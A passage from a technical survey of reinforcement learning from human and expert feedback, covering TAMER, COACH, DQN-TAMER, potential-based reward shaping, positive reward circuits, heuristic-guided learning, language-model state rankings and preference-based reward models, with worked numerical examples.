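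The method estimates each trainer's reliability partly from the learner's own experience of the task's reward. When that reward is very rare, the learner has less to check the labels against, so the estimates are likely to take longer. The method also uses a single reliability per trainer for the whole task, so it would not capture that an expert is excellent in open corridors but very poor near ghosts.

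### Better or worse than usual

TAMER and Advise assume that an expert would judge the same action in the same state the same way throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do this. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, some trainers saw it walk straight through the forbidden cells, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the ideal route. In the third and last episode, every trainer saw it take the roundabout route.

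The trainers scored each step from −50 to 50, and their scores for an identical step depended on how the dog had behaved before. For the first step of the last episode, the average was 9.8 among those who had seen the dog do worse before, −18.3 among those who had seen no change, and −10.8 among those who had seen it do better.

In the study, people praised improvement and criticised its absence. Their scores for steady and declining dogs did not differ reliably, so there is no sign that they judged how much a dog's performance had declined. This result fits Ji and Chen's later finding that the GUIDE trainers scored near-identical behaviour differently at different times.

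MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a better model of such feedback. At the junction, suppose the return is 0 for west, 5 for east and 10 for north. A learner that goes west 90% of the time and takes each of the other exits 5% of the time has an average return of 0.75. The advantage of east is its return minus this average, 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the learner later goes north 90% of the time and takes each of the other exits 5% of the time, its average rises to 9.25 and the advantage of east falls to −4.25. Praise for going north shrinks too, from 9.25 to 0.75.

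Well-studied training schedules from behaviour analysis follow the same pattern, and MacGlashan and colleagues argue that learning programs should be able to benefit from it. The trainer rewards a rough attempt at first, expects more later, and gives less praise as the right behaviour becomes routine. Advise would treat the early praise for going east as mistaken labels, which the later criticism would only cancel out.

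Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback directly into a standard learning rule. The expert's feedback f takes the place of the critic's estimate of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the policy, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and the absence of feedback leaves it unchanged.

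A known result is that if f equals Q(s, a), the average of these updates points in the direction that raises the expected return. Subtracting the same amount from f for every action in a state leaves that average unchanged, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). So if the expert's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

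An expert can give the exact advantage only by knowing how the learner currently behaves and what return each action would bring. People estimate these by watching the learner, but a program has to recalculate the value of the learner's policy each time the policy changes. This is easy on a small grid but takes a lot of computation elsewhere.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran such a program on an 8 × 5 grid. The learner had to get from one corner to another along an edge of cells it was supposed to avoid. They compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action from rewards. Each learner received three kinds of simulated feedback, with 99 runs for each combination:

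| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only: 5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell | learned well | could fail to learn | did poorly |
| The same, plus 1 for each best action elsewhere | did poorly | did best | did well |
| Advantage under the current policy | mostly did poorly; 14% of runs still did after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | did best |

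Each method did best with the feedback it assumes. Q-learning failed on the second kind because it learned to go round in circles to collect positive feedback. COACH did poorly with the task reward because this version applied feedback only to the latest action. When the researchers applied feedback to earlier actions as well, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

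TAMER also had trouble with changing feedback on a real robot. A trainer used many rewards in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was lower than the predicted score for staying, so it pulled that score below the one for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) later developed COACH for deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

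Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, show that COACH can settle on a poor policy when the feedback is the task's reward or a simple right or wrong, because it ignores the discount factor. For example, with γ = 0.5, getting 10 points now is better than getting 4 now and 10 at the next step, which is worth only 4 + 5 = 9. COACH counts the second option as 14 and picks it. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, though with task rewards it may reach only a local optimum or another point where progress stalls.

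Guarantees of this sort are rare. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classes TAMER as a replacement for the task's reward, and Advise and COACH as guidance for the policy. Of the three, the survey reports a formal result only for COACH. It is local convergence, which does not ensure that the learner learns the best policy for the original task.

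### When feedback comes late

People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. If the learner acts several times a second, a "good" may arrive after it has taken another action, and it must then work out which action the feedback refers to. This second credit assignment problem is much smaller than tracing a reward at the end of an episode, but it is still enough to spoil the feedback. A program that answers before the next action avoids this problem, unless researchers build in a delay.

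Knox and Stone solve this by spreading the credit over recent actions according to how long people usually take to react. In their Mountain Car test, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. An action that began 150 milliseconds before the feedback gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it in time. The action before that gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. COACH instead moves the feedback back by a fixed number of steps, then gradually reduces its influence on earlier actions.

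*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studies delayed feedback with a simulated expert. In its model, 30% of the feedback refers to the latest action, 60% to the one before, and 10% to the one before that. A learner that attaches all feedback to its latest action therefore credits the wrong action 70% of the time. If it steps towards the goal and then back, it may credit the second step with the praise for the first.

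Their learner has no access to these percentages. It treats the last three actions as equally likely targets and uses each answer to train its predictions for all three. This trains some predictions on answers meant for other actions, but these errors tend to average out when the learner reaches the same state by different routes. The test of this wrong assumption was fairly gentle, since the true delays always fell within the three steps the learner allowed for.

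DQN-TAMER keeps two separate estimates. One is Q̂(s, a), the long-term value that a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network, or DQN) learns from the task's reward. The other is Ĥ(s, a), the expert's score as Deep TAMER predicts it. The learner combines them only when it chooses an action, as in action biasing:

a = the action with the largest α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the learner multiplies the expert's weight α_h by 0.9999, so the expert has a strong influence on early exploration and almost none on the finished policy.

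Arakawa and colleagues tried this on two games, with 30 runs for each method. In an 8 × 8 maze, the learner starts five steps from the goal, loses 0.01 points per step and earns 1 point for arriving. In a taxi game on a 5 × 5 grid, the learner must pick up a passenger and take them to the right place. The expert gives 1 when a move shortens the distance to the current target and −1 otherwise. It measures that distance in rows and columns and ignores the walls, so its feedback in the maze amounts to a hand-written reward.

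Adding the feedback to the task's reward improved on plain DQN in the maze, but only when the feedback arrived without delay. Less frequent feedback hurt every method, Deep TAMER most of all. DQN-TAMER handled delayed and infrequent feedback best, because it allowed for delay and could also learn from the task's reward.

The researchers then stopped the expert's feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from. DQN-TAMER kept improving in both games and did better than the other methods. In a demonstration, it also learned to drive a small robot car through a real maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback, even though the program that read them confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time.

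The designer has to judge how quickly the expert's influence should fade. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) includes one learner whose teacher stops abruptly and another whose teacher's influence fades gradually. Advise needs no such schedule, because it expresses both the labels and the learner's experience as probabilities. DQN-TAMER adds quantities on different scales, so the expert's influence also depends on the size of the task's rewards, which reach 1 in the maze and 20 in the taxi game.

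Its schedule lowers the expert's weight according to the number of steps taken, regardless of the learner's progress. An attempt at the maze can last up to 1,000 steps, so ten failed attempts would cut the weight to 0.37 before the learner had ever reached the goal.

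## Feedback added to the reward

DQN-TAMER keeps the expert's scores separate from the task's own reward, r. GUIDE adds them to r as an extra reward, F, a technique called reward shaping. Researchers still judge the finished policy by r alone, but the learner receives only the sum, r + F. If a policy that neglects the task earns a higher total, the learner will learn that policy.

### Positive circuits

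Suppose a learner stands five steps from a goal worth 10 points, with a discount factor of 0.99. An expert gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. If the learner walks straight to the goal, its return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns a point on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

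The learner therefore does best by never reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the praise. The goal would have to be worth nearly 49 points for finishing to earn more. The expert correctly praises each step forward but doesn't penalize steps back. If it also subtracted a point for each step away from the goal, walking back and forth would earn only about 0.5 points.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits, which are loops that bring the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount the best-known case, which is older, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a learner rewarded for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in a loop instead.

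Feedback from people tends to create such circuits because people praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents with TAMER and found that 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, while one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

Knox and Stone then took learned copies of 19 trainers' feedback on Mountain Car and used each copy as a learner's only reward. At low discount factors, the learners did well. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 learners ended up failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps, the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 failed. The failed learners generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

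The 19 people had trained learners that acted only on the immediate score, so they might have judged a learner differently if it also counted future scores. To check, Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot on a 30-cell grid, with the discount factor set in advance to one of five values. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit, including half of those from people who had mostly criticised.

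A discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, removes the problem. But the feedback can then teach only which action to take in each state, not what the goal is, so the learner cannot use it to plan a new route when something blocks the old one. Knox and Stone (2014) also tried letting the task continue after the learner reaches the goal, so that reaching it no longer cuts off future praise. This reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, and people could then train agents that looked ahead.

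*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the same problem when adding feedback to the score of a video game. A person watched replays and marked actions and states as good or bad, and a neural network learned to predict the marks. When the network was confident enough, the learner received 0.2 points for taking the action the network predicted to be best and 0.1 for reaching a good state. There was no penalty for bad actions. To stop the learner from collecting bonuses in a loop, *FRESH* added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed from one step to the next. This catches a learner that is stuck in one place but could miss a longer loop through different screens.

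The method worked well on both games tested. In Bowling it averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, while the best standard algorithm in the comparison averaged 70.5. In Skiing it matched the human expert. Deep TAMER, which ignores the game's score, had already averaged about 180 in Bowling, so most of the gain there probably came from the feedback rather than combining it with the score. Xiao and colleagues suggested turning the bonuses into a potential, which would have removed the need for the penalty.

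### The shaping theorem

A potential Φ gives every state a number, such as how promising the state looks to an expert. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add the change in potential as a reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the learner leaves and s′ is the state it reaches. For any Φ, the best policies are the same with the extra reward as without it.

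The proof is to add up the extra rewards over an episode. The reward at step t counts for γᵗ of its value, so the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The learner gains γΦ(s₁) for reaching the first new state and loses the same amount for leaving it. Every other state along the way cancels too. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gets the same extra return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

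In the example of the five-step walk, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 points, and stepping back again costs 0.95. Over a whole episode, both ways of behaving gain exactly 5 points:

| Behaviour | Task's reward only | With 1 point per step forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
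| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |

With the potential, walking to the goal is better by 9.6 points, just as it was without any shaping.

The potential has to be 0 in final states, the states that end an episode. Suppose a maze has a treasure worth 10 points next to a pit that ends the episode and is worth nothing. If the designer gives the treasure a potential of 0 but leaves the pit at 15 because it is so close to the treasure, the leftover term gives more reward for falling into the pit than the treasure is worth. Bahrpeyma notes that a learned potential will not necessarily be 0 in final states, so the designer has to set it.

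Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of extra reward, except a rescaling of the task's reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. FRESH's bonuses worked in two games, but they aren't guaranteed to work in a third.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem does not cover how quickly the learner improves. If the potential had the wrong sign and was highest far from the goal, the best policy would still be to walk to the goal, but the learner would at first tend to move away from it. Bahrpeyma explains that, for a learner that keeps a table of values, potential shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of 0. The potential therefore serves as a first guess at the values, and the learner has to correct a bad guess through experience.

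The equivalence may not hold for neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential clearly affected how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although the constant should not change which policy is best.

The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed, whereas a learned expert may change during training. Suppose the learner reaches a state when its potential is 5, and the expert then lowers it to 4. Ignoring the discount, the learner gains 5 for arriving but loses only 4 for leaving, so it keeps a point that it did nothing to earn. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to prevent this. Let Φₖ be the potential when the learner leaves a state and Φₖ₊₁ the potential when it reaches the next one:

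F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Each state now has the same potential on arrival and on departure, so the terms cancel again.

Many learners also store past steps and train on them later. Updating the potential on only one side of a stored step breaks the cancellation. If the program updates both sides, the reward is a proper potential difference at that moment, but it changes whenever the expert does, so the learner has to keep revising what it has learned. According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem does not establish how well learning works under these conditions.

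### Turning advice into a potential

Experts often judge actions, but the potentials described so far depend only on states. Giving each state-action pair a potential, Φ(s, a), would cover actions, but the expert's encouragement can then cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives both pairs a potential of 1. When the learner takes the action in the first state and then again in the second, the difference in potential is 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring the discount), so the first action earns no extra reward.

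Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert give any reward it likes, R†(s, a), and have a program find a potential that reproduces it. The program learns a second set of values alongside the main one, using the expert's reward with its sign reversed. Once these values have settled, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left side is the shaping reward, so on average the learner receives what the expert intended.

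One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, and a discount factor of 0.99. The expert gave 1 point for every move right or down. When the agent received these points directly, it found a loop of moves that kept earning points, and it got worse with practice. When the program first converted the points into a potential, the agent learned much faster than one without advice.

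In a second test, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the expert rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The raw points did less harm here, because the task is to keep going as long as possible. A wobbling pole would still earn more points than a perfectly upright one, which earns none. The learner given the converted advice was the first to learn to balance the pole.

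However, the guarantee holds only if the learner adds Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before choosing an action, because each estimate is the action's true value minus Φ(s, a), and Φ differs between actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues add back only the starting value of Φ, which they set to 0, so in practice they make no correction. But Φ moves away from 0 during training. Once it has settled, the shaping reward equals the raw advice on average, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate faces the original circuit again. The grid test lasted only 100 episodes, which may have been too few for the problem to appear.

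Bahrpeyma describes one remedy, a class of methods in which the influence of the advice vanishes over time, so that the learner ends up with the right policy for the original task.

Another method is to give a bonus early and subtract it later. Forbes and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for bonuses that reward curiosity, but the same arithmetic applies to an expert's praise. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus ten steps later takes a deduction of 1.11 points, because later rewards count for less. If the program cancels every bonus this way before the episode ends, their discounted total is 0 whatever the learner did. This works only for tasks that end. In 2025 the same group published a version without that limit, which uses the learner's value estimates to correct a bonus when it would change which action is best.

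### An expert's value estimates as a potential

The most informative potential is the value of each state under the best policy, V\*. In the five-step example, the goal is worth 10 points, so V\* is 9.61 at five steps away, 9.70 at four and 9.51 at six. With these values as the potential, the learner's reward for a step forward is

0 + 0.99 × 9.70 − 9.61 = 0

and for a step back it is

0 + 0.99 × 9.51 − 9.61 = −0.19

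The best action always scores 0 on average, and any worse action scores less. This score is the action's advantage under the best policy. The learner can so see a mistake immediately, instead of having to trace a distant reward back to the step that earned it.

An ordinary algorithm still won't take full advantage of this, because it doesn't know that it can stop looking ahead. It goes on estimating returns a hundred steps into the future, with all the errors that this involves. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the learner's horizon as well. Their method takes an expert's guess h(s) at the value of each state and a number λ between 0 and 1, and changes both the reward and the discount factor:

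r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

γ̃ = λγ

At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the learner considers only the immediate reward and the expert's estimate for the next state. For values in between, it estimates part of the future reward itself and relies on the expert for the rest.

If the expert's values are exact, any λ leads to the right policy. The next state contributes (1 − λ)γV\* through the reward and λγV\* through the learner's own estimate, and the two always add up to γV\*. The learner could set λ to 0 and choose correctly one step at a time.

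If the expert's values are wrong, a small λ makes the learner repeat the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert gives a dead end in the maze a value of 12, when its true value is 9.51 because the goal is six steps away. The learner can stand still there and collect (1 − λ) × 0.99 × 12 points at every step. At λ = 0.9 this adds up to 10.9, so the learner never leaves. At λ = 0.99 it adds up to only 6.0, so the learner leaves for the goal.

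Cheng and colleagues divide the shortfall of a learned policy into two parts. Regret is what the learner loses by solving the altered task imperfectly, and bias is what it loses because the altered task is not the real one. A shorter horizon makes regret easier to reduce with limited experience but leaves more room for bias. If the expert's values are all within ε of the true ones, apart from a constant that makes no difference, then

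bias ≤ ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

At a discount factor of 0.99, the trade-off looks like this, taking the horizon to be 1/(1 − λγ) steps:

| λ | Horizon in steps | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ε |
| 0.9 | 9 | 119ε |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,550ε |
| 0 | 1 | 10,000ε |

These are worst cases. At λ = 1, for example, the learner solves the real task, so there is no bias. Cheng and colleagues start with a smaller λ and raise it towards 1, so that the learner relies on the expert early and on its own experience later.

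The expert does not need to be good at the task. On a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared values from a policy that moved at random with values from a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less reward from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as the true ones. At λ = 0.5, the learner found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's.

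Underrating states is also safer than overrating them, because an overrated state can trap the learner, as the dead end did. If h is the true value of some policy, even a mediocre one, the learner can always do at least as well in the altered task as h predicts. The bias then depends only on how far h underrates the states that the best policy passes through. Accurate estimates of a trained policy's own returns would meet this condition, but a language model's guesses might not.

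Cheng and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 at every step until it did. The expert's estimate was based on the distance between the arm and the target, which makes it closer to a hand-written reward. A standard algorithm struggled both alone and with potential shaping from the same estimate. The version with a shorter horizon reached the best performance much faster.

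In four other tasks, the rewards were frequent and a neural network learned the values from recordings of partly trained policies. The method again sped up learning, although the gain was small in one task and the learner may have settled on a worse policy in another. Ordinary potential shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues say this is because it changes the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and does not shorten the horizon. On a hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped when they raised it above 0.98. The shorter horizon therefore seems to explain much of the gain.

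### Rankings from an unreliable language model

A language model can supply a potential without estimating any values. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, describes each of two consecutive states to the model and asks which is closer to completing the task. A neural network then learns a score σ(s) for every state that fits the answers, and the learner's reward is the change in score:

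rₜ = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

Earlier methods used the score itself as the reward. Using the difference between two states' scores instead helps when the model is unsure. If the model gives conflicting answers to the same question, the network learns similar scores for the two states. The reward for moving between them is then close to 0, so the learner gets little guidance there but isn't misled.

Lin tried four language models on a grid where the agent must fetch keys and open two locked doors. GPT-4 ranked 99% of the pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 90%, Mixtral 60% and Llama-3 8B 58%. With the two better models, the agent learned faster from changes in score than from the scores themselves, and ended with a higher reward. With the two weaker models, neither kind of reward worked, even with only one door. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

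Repeating the questions can make up for a weak model. Lin simulated rankings that were right only 60% of the time, with random errors. With ten answers for each pair, the agent performed almost perfectly on the two-door grid after training. If the ten answers are independent, the majority is right for 63% of pairs, tied for 20% and wrong for 17%. The network can average out many of the remaining errors across similar states.

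Real models may make the same mistake every time, and then repeating the question doesn't help. Still, agents learned fastest when Mixtral was asked each question five times in all four tasks where Lin tried it, including the grid with one door.

Consistent mistakes did cause trouble with a hopping robot. The prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in the two states, and Lin suspects that the weaker models rewarded speed alone, although the robot also had to stay upright. The scores themselves worked better than the changes in score with these weaker models, but slightly worse with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B.

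Lin describes the reward as potential-based, but the shaping theorem doesn't apply because this reward replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it. If a proper potential difference were the only reward, every policy would get the same return, and the learner would have no reason to prefer one over another. Lin also leaves out the discount factor. Without any discounting, the rewards add up to the final score minus the first one, so a direct route to the goal earns no more than a long detour. Lin's agents therefore needed a penalty for each step or a discount on later rewards. They were less sensitive to the size of the penalty than agents that used the scores directly.

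### Step scores from a pre-trained player

Xu (2026), in *StepScorer*, uses the value estimates of a player that has already learned the game. After each action, the program calculates the regret, which here means how much worse the action is than the player's preferred one:

regret(s, a) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a)

Here Q is the player's estimate of an action's value and a\* is the action with the highest estimate. The learner trains on the task's reward minus the regret.

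Xu tested this on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land safely on a pad. With the regret signal, the learner took about 350 episodes to reach an average reward of 200, compared with more than 550 without it. After 200,000 training steps, its average reward was 300, compared with 140 without the signal.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the expert. A hand-written reward based on the physics of landing reached the threshold in 400 episodes without any regret signal, and the 350-episode result is labeled in the same comparison as regret and physics combined. If that label is right, adding the regret signal saved only 50 episodes. The player had also trained for 500,000 steps beforehand, more than twice as many as the learner. LunarLander is not a strong test of sparse rewards either, because the standard version rewards the craft at every step for approaching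 the pad and slowing down.

Xu presents the regret signal as an approximation to potential shaping. If the player's estimates were exact, potential shaping would turn the task's reward into minus the regret, as in the maze, where a step forward scored 0 and a step back −0.19. Xu's formula instead adds the task's reward to minus the regret, so it counts that reward twice. This does no harm with a perfect player, because the best policy has no regret anywhere.

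With an imperfect player, the learner loses points whenever it finds an action that the player underrates, and these losses don't cancel out over the episode. Since the signal never adds points, it cannot by itself create a loop that the learner can repeat to gain points. But if the learner loses enough points on every step, it may do better by ending the episode early, even with a crash.

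## Learning a reward from judgements of longer behaviour

An expert who scores every action, as Xu's trained player does, has to know how good each action is. Watching two short clips of behaviour and picking the better one is often easier. The learner can't use that choice directly, because each clip may contain dozens of actions. A second program, the reward model, estimates a reward for each step that would explain the expert's choices, and the learner trains on those rewards.

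### From choices to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. The learner acts and trains on the current reward estimate, r̂. The program picks pairs of clips from the learner's behaviour and sends them to the expert. It also trains the reward model, a neural network that produces r̂, to fit the expert's answers, or labels.

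The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For clips A and B,

P(expert prefers A) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)), where S = Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)

B-Pref's imperfect teachers use a version of this formula to turn known rewards into choices. The reward model works backwards from choices to rewards.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 in clip A and 1 in clip B. The predicted probability that the expert prefers A is then e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8 = 0.88. The reward model's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice, which is 0.13 if the expert picks A and 2.13 if the expert picks B. A surprising answer therefore changes the rewards much more than an expected one. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

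Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the effect of a mistaken answer on an obvious pair.

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions, so the choices can't show whether an ordinary step is worth 1 point or −1. In a task that ends on success, that could determine whether the learner finishes quickly or delays. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, though they did so because an early ending can itself reveal what the task is.

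### Credit inside the clip

Suppose clip A has three steps. A robot arm grasps a cup in the first and does nothing in the other two. Step rewards of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both add up to 3, so both give the expert's choice the same probability, 0.88. But a learner trained on the first set learns to grasp the cup, while a learner trained on the second earns as much for doing nothing as for grasping it. Credit assignment is therefore still a problem within the clip, but a smaller one, since the reward has to be divided among the steps of a clip instead of those of a whole episode.

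Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this is a core weakness of existing methods. Training checks the reward model only on sums over whole clips, but the learner then uses its predictions for single steps. Their method never divides the credit. It fits an advantage for each clip and trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving every action in a clip the same weight:

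w = exp(A_clip / λ)

With λ = 1, the policy copies the actions in a clip with a total of 3 about 7.4 times as strongly as those in a clip with a total of 1. PAWS did better than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm and walking tasks. But the policy still copies the idle steps in the winning clip as strongly as the grasp, and only other clips can correct this.

### What narrows the answer

Overlapping clips help to separate the two explanations. If the window moves one step later, the clip loses the grasp and gains another idle step. If idle steps are worth 0, the new total is 0, and the expert should prefer clip B with probability 0.73. If they are worth 1, the total is still 3, and that probability is 0.12. An answer of "B" therefore favours the explanation that idle steps are worth 0 by about 6 to 1.

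This works because the network gives similar steps similar rewards. Idle steps appear in both winning and losing clips, while successful grasps appear mostly in winning ones. Similarly, a learner can find the three presses that matter on the fifty-press lock by comparing successful attempts.

The clips also have to cover the learner's current behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes taught the learner to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

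With shorter clips, the credit for each judgement is divided among fewer steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes instead, and suggests that the harder credit assignment may have caused some of the noise in its results. But a very short clip contains little information. When Christiano and colleagues cut the clips to single frames on the robot tasks, the learner did much worse with the same number of labels. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People also needed time to understand what they were seeing, so the researchers settled on clips of one to two seconds. A program doesn't need that time and could judge many short clips quickly.

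The reward model can also learn that some steps matter more than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

S = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

Each reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and each weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. In a maze task, they rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The learner trains on r̂ₜ alone, so the weights affect the policy only through the rewards the model learns alongside them.

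Kim and colleagues tested three reward models on recorded attempts at four versions of the maze task. A score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's level:

| Reward model | Labels from people | Labels from a scripted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only, equal weights | 20 | 26 |
| Earlier steps too, equal weights | 24 | 39 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 50 |

A learner trained on the task's own reward scored 59. The Preference Transformer's advantage may not come from the weights alone, since its type of network also differs from that of the other two models. On robot-arm tasks with human labels, its average success rate was 75%, compared with 73% for the simplest model.

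*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead sets the weights by comparing each step with expert demonstrations. When the researchers made the weights more even, both the credit assignment and the learner's performance got worse.

### When every answer is a tie

When the reward is sparse, a scripted teacher that compares clips by adding up their rewards calls any two unsuccessful clips a tie. The reward model fits a tie best by giving both clips the same total. If nearly all the answers are ties, the model learns to score all failures equally, and the learner is no better off than it was without the teacher.

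On the ten-press lock, only about one pair of random attempts in 524,000 includes a success. If the teacher compares 1,000 pairs, the chance of even one answer other than a tie is about 0.2%. Shortening the clips makes credit assignment easier, but when the reward is sparse, fewer of the clips contain a reward, so an even larger share of the comparisons are ties.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a scripted teacher that gave up to 6,800 labels per game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two adventure games where points are rare, many of the pairs it compared were ties, and the learner made no progress from comparisons alone.

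The learner first imitated recordings of an expert player. The program then paired clips of the learner's early attempts with clips from the recordings and automatically marked the expert's clip as better. These labels, which are never ties and take no extra work from the expert, improved the results in both games. Even so, the learner reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while the expert player averaged about 33,000.

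Another solution is to give the scripted teacher more knowledge. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe a teacher that uses a trained expert's value estimates, Vₑ. It measures how much value the learner lost over a clip of H steps:

gap = Vₑ(s₀) − (Σₜ γᵗrₜ + γᴴVₑ(s_H))

For the learner that starts five steps from a goal worth 10 points, with a discount factor of 0.99, walking three steps towards the goal gives a gap of 9.61 − 0.97 × 9.90 = 0. Walking three steps away gives a gap of 9.61 − 0.97 × 9.32 = 0.56. Both clips have a total reward of 0, but this teacher prefers the one that moves towards the goal.

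The gap is the negative of the total reward that potential-based shaping would give over the clip, with Vₑ as the potential. The gap may also be closer to how people judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues in which a similar measure predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

Kim and colleagues' scripted teacher may also have used more information than the maze's sparse reward provides. In one of their examples, the teacher prefers a clip because the robot is closer to the goal. Their results with scripted labels therefore don't show that a sparse reward is enough.

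### People's labels against synthetic ones

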